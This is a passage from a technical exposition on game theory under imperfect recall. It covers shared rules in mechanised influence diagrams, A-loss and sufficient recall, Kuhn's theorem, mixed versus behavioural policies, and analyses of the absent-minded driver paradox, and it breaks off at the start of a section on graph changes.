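For this to work, the value of D has to be a probability of exiting rather than an action. If the driver drew an action at D and both chance nodes copied it, she could never continue at one junction and exit at the other. But Hammond and colleagues' definition allows each variable only finitely many values, and there are infinitely many probabilities between 0 and 1. To keep to the definition, a modeller could let the driver choose from a finite set of probabilities, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

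With this encoding, the memory test also no longer detects the driver's absent-mindedness. She now makes only one decision, so she automatically has perfect recall. In Fox and colleagues' encoding, she fails the test, and the shared rule shows why.

Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, attach a rule to each information set instead of each decision variable. Their information sets consist of the values that an agent observes and the actions available to it. They study agents who may be wrong about which game they are playing, such as an AI system that mistakes a test of its honesty for a test of its capabilities. An agent has to behave the same way in situations it can't distinguish, even if those situations belong to different games.

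In an ordinary MAID, a rule covers one decision in all its contexts, whereas in Foxabbott and colleagues' version it covers one context at every decision where that context can arise. Their proof that equilibria exist covers only games with perfect recall, so they don't need to consider absent-mindedness. Under their definition, the driver would automatically get a single rule, because she observes nothing and has the same two actions at each junction. Forgetful Bob would also get a single rule, but he should have two. To keep them separate, the modeller would have to give his actions different names at each decision, such as "submit heads" and "confirm heads".

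Attaching rules to contexts makes it easy to represent an agent who is only sometimes lost. Suppose each junction has a numbered sign, but fog may hide it. The driver then needs one rule for seeing a 1, one for seeing a 2, and one for seeing only fog. Only the fog rule applies at both junctions. In a mechanised graph, two decisions share either an entire rule or nothing, but the modeller can get around this by listing "1", "2" and "fog" as possible observations at both junctions and drawing one shared rule with three contexts. Sharing the whole rule doesn't restrict the driver's choices, because a 1 never appears at the second junction or a 2 at the first.

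### Finer distinctions in game trees

Researchers who work with game trees draw finer distinctions. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites a result by Klaus Ritzberger that splits perfect recall into three independent properties: players never forget what they did, never forget what they knew, and can always tell past, present and future apart. Absent-mindedness violates the third property, since it makes an information set come after itself. Fox and colleagues' notion of forgetfulness covers violations of the first two.

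Forgetting one's own actions is a milder problem than forgetting what one knew. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) uses a condition called A-loss recall, under which a player may forget what she did at an earlier point but not which point it was. The condition holds if, for any two nodes in the same information set, the player's own histories leading to them are either identical or first diverge where she took different actions at the same earlier information set. Every player with perfect recall has A-loss recall, and no player with A-loss recall is absent-minded.

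Forgetful Bob has A-loss recall because on game day he can't tell whether he submitted heads or tails, and those two histories diverge at his own action. The taxi that remembers its price but forgets the quota doesn't have A-loss recall, because its histories diverge at what it observed, before it took any action. Gimbert and colleagues (2020) call this signal loss.

A modeller can easily establish A-loss recall from the dotted edges. It holds if each decision has its own rule and an agent that observes a chance variable or another player's decision also observes that variable at all its later decisions. The only edges that can be missing then come from the agent's own earlier decisions, so any two histories that the agent confuses must diverge at one of its own actions.

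A-loss recall and sufficient recall are different conditions, and neither implies the other. Forgetful Bob has A-loss recall, but he lacks sufficient recall because his two rules are relevant to each other. The taxi that has to report only its price, and remembers only its price, lacks A-loss recall because it has forgotten the quota. It still has sufficient recall, because the quota has no bearing on the report and its rules form no cycle. The conditions differ because A-loss recall depends only on what a player forgets, whereas sufficient recall also depends on what affects the payoffs.

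A further complication is that A-loss recall is a property of a particular tree, and one MAID can correspond to several trees. Gimbert and colleagues' 2025 paper gives an example of a team, treated as a single player with imperfect recall. A die comes up 0, 1 or 2, and each of two teammates chooses heads or tails. They win if their choices match when the die shows 0 or 2, or differ when it shows 1. One teammate can tell whether the die shows 2, and the other sees nothing.

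If the informed teammate moves first, the team suffers signal loss, because the uninformed teammate doesn't know what the other saw. But neither teammate sees the other's choice, so we can reverse the order of their moves without changing the game. The informed teammate then moves last, knowing about the die but not the other's choice. The team has forgotten only an action, so the new tree has A-loss recall. A MAID has no edge between the two choices, so the same diagram represents both trees.

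Reordering the moves doesn't always produce a game with A-loss recall. But Gimbert and colleagues show that any game without absent-minded players has an equivalent game with A-loss recall, although the new game may be exponentially larger. In this sense, all forgetfulness can be reduced to forgetting one's own actions. The result doesn't extend to absent-minded players.

### Shared rules without absent-mindedness

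Absent-mindedness can also be seen in the form of a player's expected utility. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes expected utility as a polynomial in the probabilities the player chooses. If no path enters an information set twice, no term of the polynomial contains the same probability twice, or two probabilities from the same information set. The expected utility is then linear in the probabilities at each information set when those at the others are fixed. The driver's expected utility contains the term (1 − p) · p, so it is not linear in p.

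Gimbert and colleagues (2020) show that one can build a one-player game for any polynomial. They produce a term in x² by putting two nodes from the same information set on one path, so that the player reaches that term's payoff only by taking the same action at both.

The definition for mechanised graphs is broader than the one for trees. It requires only two edges from one rule node, whether or not both decisions matter in the same play, whereas the tree definition requires a single path to enter an information set twice. Fox and colleagues don't discuss this mismatch, but it follows from their definition and is easy to show with an invented example.

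Suppose chance puts the driver on one of two roads with equal probability. Each road has one exit, and she doesn't know which road she is on. Exiting pays 0 on the first road and 4 on the second, and continuing pays 1 on either. A modeller might draw one decision for each road, give them a shared rule, and let the payoff depend only on the decision for the road that she is actually on. By the definition, the driver is absent-minded. But her expected payoff is

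½ · (1 − p) + ½ · (4p + 1 − p) = 1 + p

which is linear in p. Two draws take place in the diagram, but one of them never has any effect. The driver makes only one real decision, so there is no earlier decision for her to forget, and she loses nothing by using a pure rule. In the tree, her two nodes lie on different branches, so she is not absent-minded there. A better diagram would have a single decision node, with the payoff depending on the road and on her choice.

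If the fog never comes, the junctions with numbered signs are another example. The driver always knows where she is, but she still counts as absent-minded if the modeller has drawn a shared rule. Each context arises at only one junction, so she can choose her action at each junction separately.

*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) avoids a similar confusion in trees by reserving "absent-mindedness" for the situation in the driver's story and using "Heraclitus property" for the formal condition about paths that enter an information set twice. In a mechanised graph, a shared rule is likewise a reason to check whether two draws in the same context can affect the same play. If they can't, the agent isn't absent-minded in the driver's sense.

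### Memoryless policies in Markov games

Shared rules are routine in Markov games, in which players move between states over a series of time steps. At step t, each player i sees the current state S_t and chooses an action A_t^i. The state and the players' actions determine each player's payoff for that step, R_t^i, and the probabilities of the next state, S_{t+1}. In the diagram, the parents of S_{t+1} and of each R_t^i are therefore S_t and all the players' actions at step t.

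The laws of the game don't change over time, so one mechanism governs every transition between states. It has an edge to each state after the first. Another mechanism governs a given player's payoffs at every step. Sharing these mechanisms only means that the modeller uses the same table each time, and has nothing to do with memory.

Players in Markov games often have to use policies that are memoryless and stationary. Such a policy gives a probability distribution over actions for each state:

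π^i : S → Δ(A^i)

where S is the set of states and Δ(A^i) is the set of distributions over player i's actions. The two restrictions show up in different parts of the mechanised graph. A memoryless player sees only the current state, so the only dotted edge into A_t^i comes from S_t. The player forgets all earlier states and actions, and so has imperfect recall. A stationary policy applies the same rule at every step, so a single rule node Π^i has edges to A_1^i, A_2^i and all the later actions. The step numbers don't get in the way of sharing, because the possible states and actions are the same each time.

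By the definition, a player with a stationary, memoryless policy is absent-minded. The player draws each action independently, so they may act differently when they return to a state. If we drop stationarity but keep the player memoryless, each action gets its own rule node and the player is only forgetful. With ten states, two actions and 100 steps, a forgetful player chooses 1,000 probabilities, one for each state at each step, while a player with a stationary policy chooses ten.

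Whether this player, like the driver, can lose track of which decision it is making depends on what the states contain. If the same state can come up more than once, a player who sees it may not know whether this is the first time, and the probabilities for that state can enter the payoff more than once. If each state includes the step number, no state can come up twice, and the shared rule has separate entries for every step. The player can then do everything it could do with 100 separate rules, but it still counts as absent-minded because one rule node has edges to 100 decisions.

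## Choosing how an agent may randomise

Forgetful Bob submits a move and later has to confirm it. If he tosses one coin when he submits and another on game day, he risks a forfeit, since the two moves may differ. If he tosses a single coin beforehand and follows it both times, his moves always match. The mechanised graphs so far allow only separate tosses, because each edge from a rule node to a decision represents an independent draw. The modeller has to add a variable to let Bob use a single toss.

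### Four kinds of policy

Fox and colleagues distinguish four kinds of policy. Under a pure policy, Bob doesn't randomise; for example, he might always submit and confirm heads. The graph is the ordinary mechanised graph with deterministic rules.

Under a behavioural policy, Bob randomises when he reaches each decision. The graph is again the ordinary one, but the rules can now contain probabilities between 0 and 1. This assumes that Bob is able to randomise then, and that he can't use the result of one draw at a later decision unless a dotted edge lets him observe it.

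Under a mixed policy, Bob draws one pure policy before play and follows it throughout. Under a behavioural mixture, he draws a behavioural policy before play and then randomises at each decision using that policy's probabilities. Both require an extra node in the graph and assume that at every decision Bob remembers which policy he drew.

This is an odd assumption to make about someone with a bad memory. If Bob remembers on game day that he drew "heads both times", he can work out what he submitted, even though the graph has no edge from his first move to his second. The assumption makes sense if he carries a written plan, or if "Bob" is a team whose members agree on a plan and then act without communicating. For a single person, Fox and colleagues consider it more natural to randomise at each decision.

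### Building the correlation variable

The extra node is a correlation variable. The modeller builds it for agent i in four steps:

1. Add a decision variable C^i that belongs to agent i. It has no parents, because the agent draws its value before anything else happens.
2. Draw a dotted edge from C^i to each of the agent's original decisions.
3. Let the values of C^i be the policies that the agent might draw. These are its pure policies if it uses a mixed policy, and its behavioural policies if it uses a behavioural mixture.
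4. Add a rule node Π_C^i with an edge to C^i. Its value is the distribution from which the agent draws. The s-reachability test determines which mechanisms have edges into it, as for any other rule node.

Every rule now depends on the value of C^i as well as on what the agent observed before. If d stands for the agent's actions, their joint probability in given contexts is

Σ_c π_C(c) · Π_D π_D(d | pa_D, c)

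where the sum runs over the values of C^i and the product over the agent's original decisions. For Bob's mixed policies, the correlation variable has four values: heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–heads and tails–tails. To make his moves match, he can give heads–heads and tails–tails probability ½ each. His rules for submitting and confirming then pick out the first and second move of whichever plan he drew.

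C^i is a decision node because the agent chooses its distribution. If it were a chance node, the modeller would have to fix the probabilities in advance. The original decisions remain decision nodes because the agent also chooses how to respond to the draw. The plan names are only labels, so Bob could respond to "heads–heads" by playing tails twice. Even with a mixed policy, where the responses are deterministic, the agent chooses them separately from the distribution of C^i.

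Behavioural and mixed policies are special cases of this construction. If the agent gives one value of C^i probability 1, the first draw has no effect and the policy is behavioural, so the modeller can leave out C^i and its rule node. If the rules at the original decisions are all deterministic, the only randomness comes from C^i and the policy is mixed. If both conditions hold, the policy is pure.

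With behavioural mixtures, the third step gives C^i infinitely many values, which a MAID doesn't allow. The modeller can avoid this problem by using Carathéodory's theorem. In a game with n possible outcomes, the theorem implies that any behavioural mixture can be replaced by a mixture of at most n behavioural policies that gives the same distribution over outcomes against given opponents. C^i therefore needs only finitely many values for any particular mixture, although the modeller may not know in advance which ones.

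### Replacing one early draw with several later ones

An agent with perfect recall doesn't need a correlation variable. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) has an example with two players. Player 1 chooses a or b, and Player 2 then chooses c or d. The game ends there unless they chose b and d, in which case Player 1 chooses e or f. Suppose Player 1 uses this mixed policy:

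| Plan | Probability |
|---|---|
| a, then e | 1/12 |
| a, then f | 4/12 |
| b, then e | 2/12 |
| b, then f | 5/12 |

In an equivalent behavioural policy, Player 1 chooses a with probability 5/12, the total probability of the two plans that begin with a, and b with probability 7/12. When Player 1 moves again, they know that they chose b, which leaves only the last two plans. The probability of e is therefore (2/12) ÷ (7/12) = 2/7, and the probability of f is 5/7.

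Suppose Player 2 chooses c with probability ⅓. Under the mixed policy, the probability of b, d and e is 2/12 · ⅔ = 4/36. Under the behavioural policy, it is 7/12 · ⅔ · 2/7 = 4/36. Each of the other four outcomes also has the same probability under both policies, and this holds whatever Player 2 does.

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that in any game with perfect recall, every mixed policy has a behavioural policy that gives the same probability distribution over outcomes, whatever mixed or behavioural policies the other players use. Kuhn's theorem should carry over to MAIDs, since Hammond and colleagues show that strategies in a tree correspond to policies in a MAID. Fox also proves a version directly for MAIDs.

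Fox's proof generalises the calculation above. List the agent's decisions in order as D_1, …, D_m. For given observations, let W_j be the total probability of the pure policies that would have chosen the actions d_1, …, d_j, and let W_0 = 1. The behavioural policy is

π_Dj(d_j | pa_Dj) = W_j / W_(j−1)

If W_(j−1) is zero, the agent never reaches that context by following the mixed policy, so any distribution will do. Fox uses one that gives every action the same probability. Multiplying the rules together gives

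(W_1 / W_0) · (W_2 / W_1) · … · (W_m / W_(m−1)) = W_m

which is the probability that the mixed policy assigns to the whole sequence of actions. The agent needs perfect recall because W_j and W_(j−1) depend on its earlier actions and observations. If it has forgotten some of them, it may not be able to tell which ratio to use.

The converse also holds. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) states that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural one. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves a similar converse for a different way of representing games. Without perfect recall, there are chance probabilities and strategies for all the players such that no behavioural strategy reproduces the effect of one player's mixed strategy.

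Kuhn's theorem concerns the probabilities of outcomes, so its implications depend on how players evaluate those probabilities. Aryal and Stauber (2014), in *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players*, consider players who hold several probability distributions and judge each strategy by its worst expected payoff. For these players, analysing a game with mixed strategies is not equivalent to analysing it with behavioural ones. This difficulty does not arise in MAIDs because their agents maximise expected utility under a single distribution.

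### Hiding the first move

The conversion fails once the agent forgets its first move. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* shows this with a single player who chooses a or b, then chooses c or d without remembering the first choice. Under a mixed policy that picks "a, then c" or "b, then d" with probability ½ each, the player chooses each of the four actions half the time but never combines a with d or b with c.

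A behavioural policy consists of a probability p of choosing a and a probability r of choosing c. The draws are independent, so the four pairs have these probabilities:

| Pair | Mixed policy | Behavioural policy | If p = r = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | ½ | p · r | ¼ |
| a, d | 0 | p · (1 − r) | ¼ |
| b, c | 0 | (1 − p) · r | ¼ |
| b, d | ½ | (1 − p) · (1 − r) | ¼ |

Setting both probabilities to ½ matches how often the player chooses each action under the mixed policy, but it makes all four pairs equally likely. To avoid "a, then d", the player must set p = 0 or r = 1. Setting p = 0 excludes "a, then c", and setting r = 1 excludes "b, then d", so no behavioural policy is equivalent to the mixed one.

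Forgetful Bob has the same problem, and it lowers his expected payoff. He gets 1 if his two moves match each other and differ from Alice's, and −1 otherwise. If he mixes evenly between heads–heads and tails–tails, he wins half the time whatever Alice does, so his expected payoff is 0.

Now suppose Bob randomises separately, submitting heads with probability p and confirming heads with probability r. If Alice chooses tails, he wins with probability p · r. If she chooses heads, he wins with probability (1 − p) · (1 − r). The product of these two probabilities is p(1 − p) · r(1 − r), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller of them is at most ¼. Bob can therefore guarantee himself an expected payoff of at most ¼ · 1 + ¾ · (−1) = −½, which he gets by setting p and r to ½.

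Every behavioural policy of a forgetful agent has a mixed equivalent, although some mixed policies have no behavioural equivalent. The agent can randomly draw an action for each decision context in advance, which gives a pure policy. The probability of drawing a particular pure policy is the product of the probabilities of its actions. For example, if Bob submits heads with probability ⅓ and confirms heads with probability ¼, the equivalent mixed policy selects "heads–heads" with probability 1/12.

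A forgetful agent therefore gains nothing from behavioural mixtures. Each behavioural policy it might draw has an equivalent mixed policy, and an average of mixed policies is a mixed policy.

### The absent-minded driver's payoff

Absent-mindedness makes it impossible to write down all the draws in advance. The driver has only one decision context, so a pure policy can contain only one action, but she may need to make two draws. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) list randomisation at information sets among the issues that need care when memory is imperfect.

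The driver gets 0 at the first exit, 4 at the second and 1 if she stays on the highway. Let q be her probability of exiting each time she reaches a junction. She takes the first exit with probability q, takes the second with probability (1 − q) · q, and stays on the highway with probability (1 − q)². Her expected utility is

0 · q + 4 · (1 − q) · q + 1 · (1 − q)² = 1 + 2q − 3q²

The slope of this function, 2 − 6q, is zero at q = ⅓, where the driver's expected utility is 1 + ⅔ − ⅓ = 4/3. She then takes the first exit with probability 3/9, the second with probability 2/9, and neither with probability 4/9.

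A mixed policy can't do as well. The driver has two pure policies: always exit, which gives her 0, and always continue, which gives her 1. If she draws "always exit" with probability m, her expected payoff is 1 − m, which is at most 1. She never takes the second exit, because she would have to continue at the first junction and exit at the second, and under either pure policy she does the same thing at both.

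The even mixture of her two pure policies has no behavioural equivalent either. Under the mixture, she takes the first exit half the time and never takes the second, whereas under any behavioural policy with q strictly between 0 and 1 she sometimes takes the second. So for an absent-minded agent, neither the class of mixed policies nor the class of behavioural policies contains the other.

Behavioural mixtures include all behavioural policies, all mixed policies, and some policies that are neither. Let f be the probability that the driver takes the first exit and s the probability that she takes the second. Behavioural policies give the points on the curve s = f(1 − f), mixed policies give the points on the line s = 0, and behavioural mixtures give every point on or between the two. For example, suppose she takes each exit she reaches with probability q, and tosses a coin before the journey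 to choose between q = ⅓ and q = 1. Then f = ⅔ and s = 1/9. With the same f, a mixed policy would give s = 0 and a behavioural policy s = 2/9.

The extra options don't raise the driver's highest expected utility. A mixture's expected utility is an average of those of the behavioural policies in it, and none of these policies gives more than 4/3.

Adding a correlation variable C^i to the driver's graph can mistakenly let her follow different rules at the two junctions. Fox's version replaces the shared rule node with two deterministic ones, one for each junction, and states that the driver must do the same thing at both. This follows if the values of C^i are her pure policies and she carries out whichever she drew. But the agent is also supposed to choose how each decision responds to C^i. If the driver could choose the two responses separately, she could continue at the first junction and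 exit at the second whatever she drew, for a payoff of 4. A safer graph keeps one deterministic rule node with edges to both junctions, so that she responds to the draw the same way at both.

### When randomising pays

Fox and colleagues prove that the driver gains from a behavioural policy only because she is absent-minded. If an agent isn't absent-minded and the other agents' policies are fixed, for any behavioural policy it has a pure policy that does at least as well.

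To prove this, choose one decision D and one context pa_D, and hold fixed all the agent's other probabilities. Its expected utility is then

Σ_d π_D(d | pa_D) · λ_d + ν

Here λ_d is the expected utility that action d contributes when this context arises, weighted by the probability that it arises, and ν is the expected utility from all other cases. Neither depends on the probabilities π_D(d | pa_D), because the agent uses this part of its rule at most once in any play. The sum is therefore a weighted average of the λ_d plus a constant, so the agent loses nothing by giving probability 1 to an action with the highest λ_d. By recalculating the coefficients and repeating this step for every other context and decision, the agent reaches a pure policy with expected utility at least as high as that of the original policy.

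The argument fails for the driver because she uses the same rule at both junctions. The value of exiting depends on how likely she is to have continued at the previous junction, so changing q also changes the coefficients.

For absent-minded agents, by contrast, Fox and colleagues prove that if two decisions share a rule and have descendants among the agent's utilities, then for some probabilities and payoffs a behavioural policy does strictly better than every pure one. In their construction, the agent gets 1 for a chosen outcome in which it faces the same context at both decisions but acts differently, and 0 for any other outcome. A pure policy can never produce the chosen outcome, because a deterministic rule gives the same action each time, but a behavioural policy that gives both actions positive probability sometimes does. For instance, if the driver got 1 for taking the second exit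 and 0 otherwise, she would expect q(1 − q), which reaches ¼ at q = ½, while both her pure policies would give 0.

The condition on descendants is too weak, because the construction requires a payoff that depends on both actions together. Suppose one decision affects only the utility U_1, the other affects only U_2, and neither decision has any parents. The agent's expected utility is then the sum of two terms, each linear in q, so a pure policy is best whatever the payoffs. The result holds if at least one of the agent's utilities is a descendant of both decisions.

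A mixed policy never beats the best pure policy against fixed opponents, even for an absent-minded agent, because its expected utility is an average over pure policies. If Alice plays heads half the time, Bob can do no better than 0, which he can also get by always playing tails. Bob tosses a coin to protect himself against an opponent who adapts. If Alice can predict a pure policy, she can match it every time and leave him with −1.

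### Sufficient recall does not guarantee equivalence

Sufficient recall isn't enough for Kuhn's theorem. Fox shows this with the earlier example of an agent who observes X and chooses A, then chooses B after observing only A. Give each variable the values 0 and 1, and let X be 1 half the time. The agent draws one of two plans with equal probability:

- Set A equal to X, then set B equal to A.
- Set A to 1, then set B to 0.

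Four outcomes have probability ¼ each:

| X | A | B | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | First |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | First |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Second |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Second |

No behavioural policy can reproduce this distribution. Such a policy would need to set B to 1 half the time when X and A are both 1, but never when X is 0 and A is 1. The agent can't tell these situations apart, because it sees only A when choosing B.

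The path test shows where the extra dependence comes from. In the original graph, observing A blocks the path X → A → B, so X and B are independent given A. The correlation variable C adds the path X → A ← C → B, and observing A opens it. If A is 1 and X is 0, the agent must have drawn the second plan, so B must be 0.

The agent itself loses nothing by using a behavioural policy in this example. X can't have an edge to the agent's utility, because that would create a cycle among the agent's rules. The agent's payoff therefore depends only on A and B. It can reproduce their joint distribution by setting A to 1 always when X = 1 and half the time when X = 0, and setting B to 1 with probability ⅓ after A = 1 and never after A = 0.

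But the difference could matter to a second agent who sees B and bets on X. Under the mixed policy, B = 1 only when X = 1, so after seeing B = 1 the agent can safely bet that X = 1. Under the behavioural policy, the same bet wins only two-thirds of the time.

### How many numbers each kind of policy needs

A mixed policy can take far more numbers to describe than a behavioural one. Suppose all the agent's decisions are binary, each has its own rule, and the agent has K decision contexts in total. A pure policy specifies one of two choices in each context, so there are 2^K pure policies. A behavioural policy needs K probabilities, one for each context. A mixed policy needs 2^K − 1, one for each pure policy except the last, whose probability is fixed because the probabilities must add up to 1.

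In Fox's example, the agent has two contexts at A and two at B, so a behavioural policy needs four numbers and a mixed policy needs 15. The taxi with perfect recall has six contexts, so a behavioural policy needs six numbers and a mixed policy needs 63. For an agent with ten decisions and three binary parents for each, there are 80 contexts, and a mixed policy would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ numbers.

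The number of contexts can itself grow exponentially with the number of observed variables. For a graph with |V| variables, Fox and colleagues give worst-case bounds of order 2^|V| for behavioural policies and 2^(2^|V|) for mixed policies. A behavioural mixture has no fixed count because it is a distribution over infinitely many policies.

These figures describe the whole class, and a particular mixed policy may be much simpler. One number and two plans specify Bob's, so the modeller can give his correlation variable just two values. Before solving the game, however, it is difficult to know which plans to include.

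### Which kind to choose

If an agent has perfect recall, behavioural policies can produce every distribution over outcomes that mixed policies can, and they take fewer numbers to describe. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* attributes the near-universal assumption of perfect recall partly to the usefulness of behavioural strategies.

With imperfect recall, the modeller has to decide which kinds of randomisation the agent can physically carry out. A team that can meet beforehand but can't communicate during play can use a mixed policy. If its members can't agree on anything in advance but can randomise when they act, a behavioural policy is the better description. If they can do both, they can use a behavioural mixture. A player who follows one stationary rule in a Markov game might use a mixed policy, but would then repeat the same action on every return to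 a state.

| Policy | When the agent randomises | Numbers needed for K binary contexts | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Never | K yes-or-no entries | Simplest to describe; does as well as any other kind against fixed opponents unless the agent is absent-minded | Opponents can exploit a predictable agent; an absent-minded agent can't vary its action in the same context |
| Behavioural | At each decision | K | Compact; loses nothing under perfect recall; lets the driver reach 4/3 | A forgetful agent can't coordinate its random choices; an equilibrium may not exist |
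| Mixed | Once, before play | 2^K − 1 | Lets forgetful Bob match his moves; an equilibrium always exists | The agent must retain its plan; the description can be enormous; the driver gets at most 1 |
| Behavioural mixture | Before play and at each decision | No fixed number | Includes all the other kinds; suits a team that can plan ahead and also randomise during play | The agent must retain its draw; adds no new outcome distributions beyond mixed policies unless the agent is absent-minded |

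## Deciding what an absent-minded agent controls

The absent-minded driver's best plan is to exit with probability ⅓ at each junction, which gives her an expected payoff of 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein pointed out that she may want to abandon this plan when she reaches a junction, even though she always knew she would reach one. Whether she does depends on whether she thinks she is resetting her rule for both junctions or deciding only what to do at the junction in front of her. Drawing a shared rule node in the diagram doesn't settle which of these she is choosing.

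### Why the driver wants to change her plan

The problem arises even if the driver can't randomise. Her best plan is then to continue at both junctions, for a payoff of 1. Since this plan takes her through both, when she reaches a junction she thinks it equally likely to be either one. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2, which is more than 1. But if she would reason this way at the first junction, she would have exited there. So she must be at the first junction now, where exiting is worth 0, and she should continue after all.

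With randomisation, the argument needs a more careful calculation of her beliefs. Under the best plan, she always reaches the first junction, and she reaches the second with probability ⅔. If she repeated the journey many times and counted every junction she reached, the proportion that were first junctions would be

α = 1 / (1 + ⅔) = 3/5

Suppose she holds this belief fixed and resets her exit probability to r, both for this junction and for any later one. If she is at the first junction, she expects 1 + 2r − 3r², as she would have before setting off. If she is at the second, she expects 4r + (1 − r) = 1 + 3r. Her overall expectation is

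3/5 · (1 + 2r − 3r²) + 2/5 · (1 + 3r) = 1 + 12r/5 − 9r²/5

The slope, 12/5 − 18r/5, is zero at r = ⅔. Resetting the rule from ⅓ to ⅔ raises her expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. The paradox is that she wants to replace the plan she correctly judged to be best, even though her preferences haven't changed and she has learned nothing unexpected.

If she acted on this preference at every junction, she would exit with probability ⅔, and her expected payoff before the journey would be 1 instead of 4/3. Her belief would also be out of date, because she would reach the second junction only a third of the time. The correct α would then be ¾, and her best reset would be to exit with probability ½.

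The process settles only at an exit probability of 5/9. Under that rule α is 9/13, and when α is 9/13 the best reset is also 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein call a rule time consistent if the agent never prefers to replace it in this way. Before the journey, the time-consistent rule has an expected payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19, which is lower than the best plan's.

### Controlling only the present action

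The modified multi-selves approach divides the driver into separate selves, one for each time she has to act. A self that considers deviating assumes any other self will keep to the existing rule. Piccione and Rubinstein developed this approach in their original paper, helped by discussions with Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson.

Take the exit probability of ⅓ and the belief of 3/5 again. If the driver exits now, she gets 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second:

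3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4 = 1.6

If she continues from the first junction, she will exit at the second with probability ⅓, so she expects ⅓ · 4 + ⅔ · 1 = 2. If she continues from the second junction, she gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth

3/5 · 2 + 2/5 · 1 = 1.6

Since the two actions are equally good, she has no reason to depart from her plan.

No other exit probability has this property. If she normally exits with probability q, the expected payoff from exiting now minus the expected payoff from continuing is (2 − 6q) / (2 − q). The numerator is the derivative of 1 + 2q − 3q², her expected utility before play. She would rather exit now if q is below ⅓ and continue if it is above ⅓.

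Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an optimal behavioural policy always passes this test. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) go further and deny that there is any paradox. They argue that a driver at one junction controls only what she does there. She knows that she would reason the same way at the other junction, but she can coordinate the two choices only before she sets off.

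This resolution relies on randomisation. If the driver must choose a pure rule, neither option passes the test. A driver who always continues would rather exit now, which yields 2 instead of 1. A driver who always exits knows that she is at the first junction, and would get 4 by continuing once. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to the commentators, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) therefore maintain that the pure version is fully paradoxical. They see no reason to assume that a rational agent always has a randomising device.

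The guarantee for optimal policies also relies on the usual assumption that each decision node belongs to exactly one information set. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* relaxes this assumption and constructs a variant in which the best plan fails the test. A driver violates the assumption, for example, if she recognises the first junction when she is there but can't tell at the second junction which one she has reached.

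### Can a choice now govern a choice later?

Piccione and Rubinstein's reply sorts the papers in the journal issue by whether the agent plans before play and whether it can control its later behaviour. Most support an exit probability of ⅓, but for different reasons.

Gilboa (1997) argues in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* that decision problems should never have two nodes from one information set on the same path. He replaces the driver with two agents who are equally likely to move first, each of whom takes the other's behaviour as given. The game has one symmetric equilibrium, in which both exit with probability ⅓. It also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. The payoff is then 0 if the exiting agent moves first and 4 otherwise, for an average of 2. The driver could never achieve this average because she cannot tell which agent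 she is supposed to be. In a mechanised graph, Gilboa's agents would have separate rule nodes, so his version removes the absent-mindedness instead of representing it.

Halpern allows the driver to replan only the first time she reaches an information set. She then reasons as if she is at the first junction, where her original plan is still best. Piccione and Rubinstein object that if she can infer from wanting to change her plan that she is at the first junction, she should also be able to infer something from not wanting to change it.

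Battigalli takes an intermediate position, in which an agent can change its present action and its behaviour in situations that the original plan would never have reached, but not its behaviour in situations where the plan already applies. He has in mind a team whose members can't send each other new orders. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that someone may be able to send orders but not information. An officer watching a battlefield might be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to tell them to open fire. In a MAID, such an order would be a variable with a dotted edge into the artillery's decision.

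The best case for letting the driver reset the whole rule is one where she physically can. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine that she uses a computer program to choose her action at each junction. After the program calculates its answer, she can let it erase itself and install a fixed rule for the rest of the journey. Suppose the program recommends exiting with probability ⅓, the replacement rule exits with probability ⅔, and she believes that she would have rejected any earlier offer. By the calculation above, she expects 1.8 from accepting and 1.6 from refusing. She would always have a reason to accept some replacement unless the program recommended exiting with probability 5/9. Lipman also describes an approach that leads to 5/9, in which the driver assumes that the rule she picks now will apply at any later junction.

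Aumann and his co-authors regard the idea that the driver's choice at one junction controls her choice at the other as a kind of magic. Piccione and Rubinstein answer that it is just as mysterious to assume that a change of action is a one-off, with no bearing on what she will do in identical circumstances later. They agree that she should commit to the best plan, but they don't think the standard model of a game determines how she should reason at the junction.

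### A change in value without a change of plan

The driver's plan is worth 4/3 when she sets off and 1.6 when she reaches a junction. Grove and Halpern noticed that this is puzzling even if she never considers changing her plan. Before the journey, she would accept 4/3 as a fair exchange for giving up the game, but she would refuse it at the first junction, even though she was certain to get there.

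Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, explain the change with an example in which nobody controls the car. It exits at each of two indistinguishable junctions with probability ½. A passenger can buy a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car passes both junctions. At the start, the chance of winning is ¼, so the ticket loses $5 on average. At a junction, the passenger assigns probability ⅔ to being at the first and ⅓ to being at the second. The chance of winning is then ⅔ · ¼ + ⅓ · ½ = ⅓, so the ticket gains $3.33 on average.

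It might seem that the passenger should buy at the start, since he knows he will want a ticket later. But a policy of buying at junctions gives him one ticket if the car exits at the first and two if it gets further. Its expected value is

½ · (−30) + ¼ · (−60) + ¼ · (200 − 60) = 5

The passenger gains because he holds more tickets on the journeys where they are more likely to win. He should refuse the ticket at the start and plan to buy one at each junction, and he will still want to follow that plan when he gets there. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) also concludes that the driver's changing valuation creates no serious inconsistency in what she does.

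### What changes in the graph

The mechanised graph separates the two kinds of control. Let π be the driver's existing rule and σ an alternative. The probability of her two draws depends on where she makes the change:

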